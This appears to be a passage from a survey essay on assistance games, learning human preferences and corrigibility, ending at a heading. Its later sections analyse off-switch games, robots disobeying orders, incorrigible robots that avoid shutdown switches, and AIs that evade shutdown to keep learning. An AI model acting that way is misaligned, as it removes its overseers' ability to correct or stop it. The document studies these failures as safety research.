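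Some kinds of uncertainty offer no protection. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its proxy may be wrong but thinks errors in either direction are equally likely. These possible errors cancel out, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it were sure the proxy was right. In the three-unit example, an assistant that thought c was equally likely to be good or bad for the person, by the same amount, would ignore c. To act differently, it would need information about the direction of the proxy's error.

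In debate and amplification, the lasting error would be in the judge or supervisor. Fresh feedback can correct a reward model that mispredicts people's judgements, but not judgements that are themselves mistaken. Gao and colleagues' experiments exclude this kind of error because their stand-in for people was right by definition. Wang and colleagues argue that a model and its evaluator may come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other over repeated training. A judge who always prefers the more confident speaker would reward the same fault in every round, and more capable debaters would learn to sound more confident.

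## Can the assistant's model of human mistakes be good enough?

What an assistant learns from people's behaviour depends on its rationality model, which is its assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, and an assistant that mistakes these errors for preferences will use its skill to serve preferences nobody has. Some researchers expect models of human error to become good enough to prevent this. Others argue that an assistant can't tell from behaviour which actions are mistakes, however much behaviour it observes.

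### Three rationality models

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three rationality models. The optimality model assumes that people always choose the best action. The Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, model allows for mistakes:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is how well things go for the person if they take action a and act optimally from then on, and β measures how reliably they pick better actions. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to someone and a bag of sweets 0. With β = 0 they choose at random, with β = 0.85 they pick the apple about 70 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 95 per cent. In the third model, maximal causal entropy, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

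All three models are much simpler than people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real human data differ detectably from the data these models produce.

### How more evidence can make things worse

Suppose a person values health but picks sweets over fruit 70 per cent of the time, because sweets are hard to resist. The assistant assumes that someone who values health picks sweets 30 per cent of the time, and someone who mainly wants sweets picks them 70 per cent of the time. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the person values health.

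Each time the person picks sweets, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of "wants sweets" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each time they pick fruit, it divides the odds by the same number. Ten typical choices include seven of sweets and three of fruit, which leaves four net multiplications and raises the odds by a factor of about 30.

| Choices seen | Sweets | Fruit | Assistant's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
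| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 to 1 for health |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3.3 to 1 for health |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 8.9 to 1 for sweets |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | about 230,000 to 1 for sweets |

The assistant's belief reverses after about 14 choices. A more capable assistant that also learns from shopping lists and restaurant orders would reverse its belief sooner, and a better planner would then keep the kitchen better stocked with sweets. The proof that free information never has negative expected value doesn't rule this out, because it averages over the observations the assistant expects to make, and this person doesn't behave as the assistant expects.

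With a better rationality model, the same evidence would have helped. Suppose the assistant knew that people who value health pick sweets 70 per cent of the time and people who mainly want sweets pick them 90 per cent of the time. The 20 choices in the table would then have raised the odds that the person values health from 99 to 1 to about 2,100 to 1.

A wrong figure can do less damage than this. If the person had picked sweets 45 per cent of the time, the assistant's figure of 30 per cent would still have been wrong, but its belief in health would have grown. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that, with unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best course of action if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The person who usually gives in to sweets breaks the second condition. The optimality model tolerates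 no error. If the learner needs to rank every possible policy, not just find the best one, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

### Why behaviour fits any preferences

An assistant could try to learn the rationality model and the preferences together. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why behaviour alone can't determine both. They represent a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Applying p to R gives a policy π = p(R), which specifies what the person would do in every situation.

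Under their no-free-lunch theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever the reward. The theorem assumes the assistant already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

For example, these explanations all predict exactly the same moves from a chess player:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
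|---|---|
| To win | Tries to win and makes ordinary human mistakes |
| Nothing | Makes these moves regardless of any goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Always takes the most rewarding move |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Always takes the least rewarding move |
| To lose | Does what the first player would do with the opposite goal |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the middle three explanations degenerate pairs of planner and reward. These pairs fit the behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing about the player's aims.

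An assistant that can't rule out any of these reward functions also can't limit the damage it might do. Take the reward function with the largest gap, D, between the best and worst possible results. If the assistant's plan falls in the upper half of that gap, it falls in the lower half for the opposite reward function, which fits the person's behaviour just as well. So under at least one of the two, the plan falls short of the best possible result by at least D/2.

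Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the person's policy, and the degenerate pairs need little more. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, sketches the code for one such pair. The reward is 1 if an action matches what the person does and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.

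The sensible pair of planner and reward also has to describe human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They also admit that simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language with a one-character name for the sensible pair. Simplicity doesn't help decide whether a player wants to win or lose, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs.

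The theorem shows that an assistant needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour, but some assumptions might still work. Owain Evans and colleagues, for instance, had some success inferring the preferences of simulated people choosing between restaurants. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this was possible because Evans's team allowed only six planners, none of which worked against the person's goals.

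Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions normative. They imagine someone at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, says "I'm such an idiot" and blushes. If the assistant assumes that shame and regret usually indicate a mistake, it can conclude that the person wanted to spell the word correctly. But it must not treat the absence of shame as the goal, or it might just stop people from feeling ashamed. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share such assumptions.

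In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that any such assumption can be neutral. Someone who chooses A over B might be acting on a deep ethical commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, or trying to influence what the AI does later. Assistance games handle this by assuming that the person has a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale. Spizzirri argues that this assumption is a claim about values, and a false one, because values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a single scale. If he is right, even an assistant with a perfect account of human error would be looking for a ranking that doesn't exist. His argument is philosophical and doesn't show how much harm an approximate ranking would do.

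### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano reached a similar conclusion by asking what would remain difficult if AI researchers had unlimited computing power and data. In his "easy goal inference problem", the researchers have a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and they must use it to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even in this form.

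Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another. They probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. The difficulty matters most when people want the assistant to do better than they can, which is why he writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". A perfectly accurate model of a human city planner would let the assistant copy the planner, mistakes included. To improve on the planner, the assistant has to know which decisions to keep and which to change, and only the error model contains that information.

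Two models can predict the same human decisions but classify different ones as mistakes, so we can't judge a model of human error by its predictive accuracy. Christiano suspects that describing how people depart from rational behaviour is no easier than describing human behaviour completely. Cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the problem was never well defined.

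Steinhardt and Evans give examples of how a false assumption about someone's situation can lead to false conclusions about their values:

- **What the person can do.** If an assistant wrongly believes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it.
- **What the person knows.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An assistant that assumes they knew this may conclude that they wanted a walk.
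- **What the person is planning.** Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An assistant that believes they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

In the last case, an assistant that understands the goal could be right every time. But if it gets a few details of the plan wrong, its accuracy could fall below 99 per cent. Training for accuracy would then favour the false explanation. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more clues, since people who study for an exam work differently from people who enjoy studying. They call the objection reasonable but don't think it is safe to rely on.

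They also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. Alice might instead be a hyperbolic discounter, who gives far more weight to effort now than to effort slightly later. If a day's work feels like 1 unit of effort today but only 0.5 tomorrow, she will prefer to start tomorrow every day until the deadline.

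One model in the simulation assumed that Alice was rational apart from random errors. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole pattern to random behaviour, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. So the assistant could learn what Alice cared about by watching her only if its model already allowed for the kind of mistake she was making.

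### How accurate the model has to be

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that this holds under some conditions but that small model errors can also cause large errors in the inferred preferences.

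The negative result applies to problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They do this by making the person slightly more likely to take exactly the actions in the data. The added probability covers such narrow ranges of actions that it barely affects overall behaviour, but every observed action falls inside one of these ranges. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

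The good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving D halves the bound on the error. The constant c is larger when the person's actions more clearly indicate a single reward. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task where the assumption fails.

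They tested the result on three small grid worlds, where simulated people had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

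This supports the limited claim that a better model of people leads to a better estimate of what they want. But D compares the model with how people behave given their true reward, so nobody can measure it without knowing that reward. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew where the pad was, but they have no such answer to check against when they study what people value in life.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error in an inferred reward function by squared distance. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for eating an apple are very close by that measure but lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

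In 2024, they disproved their 2022 presumption that an almost correct discount factor would lead to an almost correct ranking. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a reward within 0.5 of the true one, a distance the paper calls very large. The same is true if the assumed model of how the world responds to actions is slightly wrong. The Boltzmann model still tolerates any error in β.

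A tiny error can matter a great deal. Suppose the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.95, and a reward function includes a bonus of 90 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. With a factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 90 on entry, so it cancels the bonus, and the assistant can't distinguish this reward function from one without either. With the true factor, the penalty is worth 95, so each visit has a net reward of −5. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the net reward would be −5,000, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. A smaller error in the discount factor would do the same damage with larger amounts.

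Hong and colleagues varied the same two quantities, the discount factor and the model of the world, and found no sudden failures. The results probably differ because the learners were allowed to infer different things. In Hong and colleagues' experiments the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the pad, so the learner could not infer huge bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. They accept that a narrower set might avoid some of their negative results, as long as it still contains the true reward. An assistant for everyday life would need a set wide enough to include what people want but narrow enough to exclude rewards with these cancelling bonuses and penalties.

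### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

People's mistakes can also show how strong their preferences are. Someone who never makes mistakes will always choose the apple, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes might choose it 60 per cent of the time if they prefer it slightly and 95 per cent of the time if they prefer it strongly.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea with simulated people in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. They gave these people biases of different types and strengths, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The assistant knew each person's bias. With enough data, it learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones for at least one strength of every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses. Optimism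 at the right strength helped most.

In a driving example, a rational driver stays behind another car whether or not they like to go fast, so their behavior doesn't reveal their preference. A short-sighted driver's behavior does, because they start to overtake only if they like to go fast.

This benefit depends on the assistant's model of human mistakes. When the assistant treated biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. But Chan and colleagues found evidence that knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was still better than assuming noisy rationality. The biases were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether an assistant could identify the right type in a real person, who may have several biases at once.

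### People who teach and people who don't

In an assistance game, the human may choose actions partly to teach the assistant, so the assistant also has to judge whether the human is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who just wants to get there is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a person who wants to teach the robot will always take the grass.

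Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. The chance rises to two-thirds if the robot assumes the person is just walking, and to 100 per cent if it assumes they are teaching. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching therefore becomes certain too easily, while one that fails to notice teaching only learns less than it could.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players share a payoff, a robot that wrongly expects teaching does at least as badly as one that fails to notice it. The proof starts with a person who isn't teaching and a robot that correctly assumes so. If the robot switches to expecting teaching, the result can't improve, because its original strategy was already the best response. If instead the person starts to teach and the robot doesn't notice, the result can't get worse, because the teaching is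 at least as useful to that robot as the person's old behaviour.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through coloured grids. Each of three colours was either safe or lost people points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route. The robot that modelled people as teachers did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly worse than the simpler robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that this was because people vary in how much they teach.

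Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting teaching has an advantage even if the model of the person is inaccurate, because it makes the robot respond more to what people do. In their example, a person and a robot each have one more block to place. In design A, both blocks go on the side. In design B, one goes on the side and the other on top, in either order. If the robot's initial belief in A is b, and a rational person places the first block on the side without intending to teach, the robot's belief in A rises to only

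2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, it reaches one-third, so the robot puts its block on top and builds B. If the person puts the first block on top instead, the robot puts its block on the side and still builds B. Whenever b is below one-third, nothing the person does can get A built. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because placing a block on the side is also a perfectly good way to start B.

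A robot that expects teaching can interpret a block on the side as a signal for A, and it becomes certain of A as it assumes the person is more rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculated this for ideal players but did not test it with people. Their example shows that ignoring teaching can also lead to much worse results. But it doesn't solve the problem in Milli and Dragan's experiment, where real people fitted the teaching model too poorly for the robot to benefit.

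### Getting a better model of people

One way to improve the rationality model is to learn people's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by comparing how people with the same bias behave in many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the result, this is difficult without prior knowledge. Learning biases is easier if the assistant knows the goal in some of the tasks. For example, it can see what mistakes people make in a game with a known score, then look for the same mistakes elsewhere. But someone who is impatient in a game may not be impatient about their health, and the assistant can't tell from the game data whether they are.

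Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other sources of information. In the sweets example, the assistant could ask the person what they want. Suppose people who value health answer "health" 90 per cent of the time, and people who mainly want sweets do so 30 per cent of the time. A "health" answer triples the odds that the person values health. But if the assistant keeps its wrong rationality model, about three more typical food choices cancel out that gain, so it would have to keep asking forever.

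The answers are much more useful if the assistant also considers a third possibility, that the person values health but gives in to temptation 70 per cent of the time. Suppose it starts by assigning a probability of 1 per cent to this, 1 per cent to a real preference for sweets, and 98 per cent to the person valuing health and rarely giving in. After 50 typical choices, it has almost ruled out the person rarely giving in and is evenly split between the other two possibilities. Both predict the same food choices, so further choices can't distinguish them. Two answers of "health" raise the odds on temptation to 9 to 1, and later food choices don't reduce them. The assistant still needs a model of how people answer questions, which could also be wrong, since some people may say "health" only because it sounds better.

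Language models could describe people in much more detail than a formula with a single β. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and the simulated people in the AssistanceZero and REVOIR experiments were already fairly realistic. But neither study tested whether more capable models are better at recognising mistakes. In the AssistanceZero experiments, the researchers also knew the plan of the house, so they could tell a misplaced block from an intended one.

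Better prediction alone doesn't separate people's mistakes from their values. A model could correctly predict every snack a person chooses without establishing whether they gave in to temptation or really prefer sweets. Milli and Dragan found a similar problem in their data, where a model that better predicted people's actions could lead a robot to worse conclusions about those people's goals.

Language models have an advantage over a record of behaviour because their training text also includes what people write about mistakes, such as regrets, apologies, advice and complaints about other people's choices. These could supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But people's judgements vary. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice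 in a simple gamble. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even if a language model could predict all of these judgements, its designers would still have to decide which ones the assistant should follow.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, the assistant could fall back on giving the person more control over what happens, even if this satisfies fewer of their preferences. This would help when the assistant's own estimate of the preference is uncertain. But in the sweets example, the assistant with the wrong model is more than 99.999 per cent sure after 50 choices, so it would not use the fallback.

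## Does a better-informed assistant still accept correction?

After 50 food choices, the assistant in the sweets example was almost certain of something false about what the person wanted. If the person now tells it to stop buying sweets, it may be sure enough to treat the instruction as one more human mistake. People could then lose the ability to correct an assistant when they most need to.

In the off-switch game, a robot that faces a rational human never gains by disabling its off switch, because the human presses the switch only when the robot's planned action would do harm. Real people sometimes press it by mistake or fail to press it when they should, so the robot has to weigh the errors a human could prevent against those the human could cause. The more the robot knows about what the human wants, the fewer of its own errors it expects the human to prevent.

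### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a robot whose belief about an action's value, U, is a normal distribution. Their Theorem 2 gives the robot's gain from waiting for the human, compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off:

Δ = σ² · E[slope of π] − |μ| · P(C)

- μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and |μ| is the size of that estimate, ignoring its sign.
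- σ is the standard deviation of the robot's belief, so σ² measures its uncertainty.
- π is the human's policy, meaning the probability that the human allows the action, given its true value.
- The slope of π is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and E averages the slope over the robot's belief.
- C is a correction, in which the human overrules the robot's own best guess. If μ is positive, this means pressing the switch. P(C) is the probability of a correction.

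The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on whether the action is good. The second is what it would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

Suppose μ is 1 and the human makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, however much is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action then jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as U passes zero. The average slope is therefore 0.8 times the probability density of the robot's belief at U = 0.

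| Standard deviation σ | σ² · E[slope of π] | \|μ\| · P(C) | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.347 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.227 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.118 | −0.10 |

The robot waits for the human while its standard deviation is above about 1.16 and bypasses the human below that. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it estimates only a 2 per cent chance that the action is harmful, but it also takes into account that the human would stop one good action in ten.

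If the robot's belief is accurate, bypassing the human is the helpful choice. When an action is worth 1, the human gains 1 if the robot goes ahead, but only 0.9 on average if it waits. If the action is really worth −1, the human loses 1 if the robot goes ahead, but only 0.1 on average if it waits. The robot can't tell these cases apart, because with a standard deviation of 0.5 it sees only about a 3 in 100,000 chance that the value is −1 or worse. The harm comes from the robot's confidence as well as its false belief, since a robot with the same mistaken average but a standard deviation of 2 would have waited.

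These figures depend on a normal distribution and a fixed error rate, but the same trade-off exists without them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers settle the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. They are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot does better by acting than by waiting if

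P(good) × P(human stops a good action) × average benefit > P(bad) × P(human stops a bad action) × average harm

In the example, as the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the left side falls from 0.14 to 0.10 and the right side falls from 0.36 to 0.004. Learning removes nearly all the harm that the robot expects the human to prevent, but it reduces the loss from the human's mistakes much less. The less informed robot would wait for a human who errs up to 22 per cent of the time. The better-informed one would wait only for a human who errs less than about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the human would have to become far more reliable for the robot to keep waiting.

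*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns from the human. The human first sends the robot some comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses these to estimate the human's tastes, then introduces a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets the human decide. The paper proves that if the human sometimes errs, the robot defers only if it is still uncertain about the human's tastes. Even an uncertain robot may not defer, because it may expect to decide better than the human. If messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's tastes won't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

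Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, unlike robots that tracked their uncertainty. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build assistants on models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network that outputs one estimate.

### Obedience declines as the robot learns

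The off-switch game involves a single decision, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a long series of them. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot treats the order as evidence of what the human wants before choosing what to do. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. The paper compares this robot with one that follows every order, and calls the average difference in reward the autonomy advantage.

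With a correct model of its owner, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. At first it knows little, so it usually has no better guess than the order. As it sees more orders, it gets better at recognising the mistaken ones, until it obeys only when the order is the best available choice. Its advantage comes from disobeying, because a robot that always obeys can't do better than its owner's orders. Owners who make more mistakes have more to gain in the long run, although the robot learns more slowly from them.

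The results change if the robot has the wrong list of things people might care about. In simulations, a robot that lacked some relevant features was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right list, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

For example, suppose a self-driving taxi judges routes only by time and price, and has three to choose from:

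- 20 minutes for £2
- 30 minutes for £3
- 40 minutes for £4

The passenger orders the 30-minute route because it follows the coast. Whatever weights the taxi gives to time and price, that route never scores higher than both of the others, so the taxi can only treat the order as a mistake. Repeating the order doesn't help. A taxi that also considered scenery could work out why the passenger chose that route. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the road signs, does much less harm. The extra feature lets the taxi explain more of the passenger's orders, so it obeys more often while it learns that the colour doesn't matter.

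Milli and colleagues used this difference to design a check for missing features. Their robot estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make the orders it has seen most probable. If the robot considers just one order, it will agree with it if some set of preferences could make that order the best choice. A robot with the right features should therefore agree with almost every order when it considers each one alone.

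During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and counts how often it would have agreed with the order. If the share is well below 100 per cent, its model probably lacks a feature, so it continues to obey. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that the robot's choices stay the same even if it is wrong about how often a noisily rational human makes mistakes, whereas the theoretically best robot's choices can change. Milli and colleagues didn't know of a similarly simple check for the theoretically best robot. A slightly less capable inference method may therefore be safer when the model is wrong.

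### Mistakes that no order can correct

A robot can also have the right list of features but an error elsewhere. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

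The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, which outweighs what the human could gain in the other games. An off switch the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to lose at least 2 by shutting down.

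Earlier theorems don't rule this out because they assume that the robot updates correctly from a correct starting point. Here the robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be in an assistance game, but its formula for the reward is wrong. Its belief about θ is therefore wrong too, and more evidence doesn't correct it.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **A switch that the robot can't ignore.** The human orders the safe action first, then shutdown. A working robot follows the first order, which is worth 1. A faulty one ignores it and the switch stops it, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can reach the switch, it does so.
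- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now stops when told to, but the working robot wants the reward too, so it never does anything useful.
- **A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing.** This is meant to make the robot indifferent to shutdown. In Carey's simple version, the robot leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, the robot avoids it.

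Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. The rest of the system would also need a small incentive to keep the module in place. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't provide one.

Milli and colleagues' check can fail in the same way. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". The human always orders the good one, so the robot predicts "a" every time and passes the check. But whenever it decides to do "a", it carries out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will believe it is obeying while it keeps running.

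A system might also lose the ideas it needs to understand a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can modify their own set of hypotheses. If an agent drops concepts that don't improve its score, it may lose some that people need when they correct it, such as consent or deception. It would then treat complaints about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. The agent would become harder to teach as it got better at its task, which is the reverse of capability's usual effect. The paper doesn't claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

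Even a correct list of possible goals may not be enough to make an assistant accept correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac connect incorrigibility to cases like their block-building example, where a robot that didn't expect to be taught could fail to build design A no matter what the person did.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects to using uncertainty as a safeguard because a capable system could resolve the uncertainty without letting people stop it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains this with an AI that considers three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and believes people know which is right. The AI starts to pursue U₁, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely.

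Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best compromise between U₂ and U₃ is worth 40 whichever goal is right, and that people pursuing the right goal themselves would achieve 60. Shutting down is then better than compromising because people, though less able than the AI, know what to aim for.

But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could, for a value of 90. It can learn from the programmers' attempt to stop it without stopping. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act.

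A system that could plan far enough ahead might resist correction long before it finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually want to act without human interference, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Its uncertainty would then not protect people even while it was still learning.

The obvious repair, making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, undermines its reason to defer. The AI defers only if it believes that what people do depends on which goal is right, and if it believes that, it can learn about the goal by watching them. If no possible observation could settle the question, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and act as though it had a fixed objective.

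None of this matters much if the AI's prior leads it to the right goal. Arbital accepts that designers could then let the AI improve itself at any speed and expect a good result. The danger is a prior that leads to a wrong goal even after the AI has seen all the evidence. In the example, the AI would still expect 90, although its goal might be terrible for people. It would also have a reason to resist changes to the prior, since a different prior would lead it to a different goal.

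*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it would welcome people's opinions, but nothing they said about colours would persuade it to stop making paperclips.

A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the problem very compelling but rejects uncertainty as a safeguard for superintelligent AI on other grounds. One possible reply is that the objection asks for something unreasonable, because people's corrections would only make things worse if the AI has correctly worked out what they want and is better at achieving it. This reply holds if the AI's prior is correct, but people want an off switch in case it is wrong.

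Arbital suggests that the AI would need to believe that its reasoning about the goal will go wrong no matter how much evidence it considers, and that people's attempts to stop it are a sign of this. Arbital leaves open how to give an AI this belief. In Christiano's form of corrigibility, the system instead stops when its overseer wants it to, whether or not the request gives it new information.

### When the assistant knows things the human doesn't

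So far, the human has always known whether the robot's action is good. But a capable assistant may have read documents the human hasn't seen or checked code the human can't follow. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference in information alone can give an assistant a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has the same goal as the human and the human is perfectly rational.

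In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
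| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which type of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, running it would be worth 2 on average, so the human allows it. Over the four combinations, always waiting is worth 1 on average.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when it has modern code. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and allows it only on version 2.0. This strategy averages 1.75 and is the best available. But the assistant bypasses the off switch whenever it has legacy code, even on version 2.0, where the human would have been right to switch it off.

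Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Even so, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the full version number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

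Better communication can also make the assistant defer less. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer without lowering the payoff. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more message can change its best strategy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. Extra information or communication never lowers the payoff when the human and the assistant both play as well as possible, but it can lead the assistant to bypass the human.

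Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human to earn a higher shared payoff may still be a bad strategy for an assistant, because the payoff in the game may not capture everything the human cares about. Their examples are small and last a single round, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. But people usually worry about shutdown because advanced AI may know far more than they do, which is the situation Garber and colleagues describe.

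### How uncertain should an assistant be?

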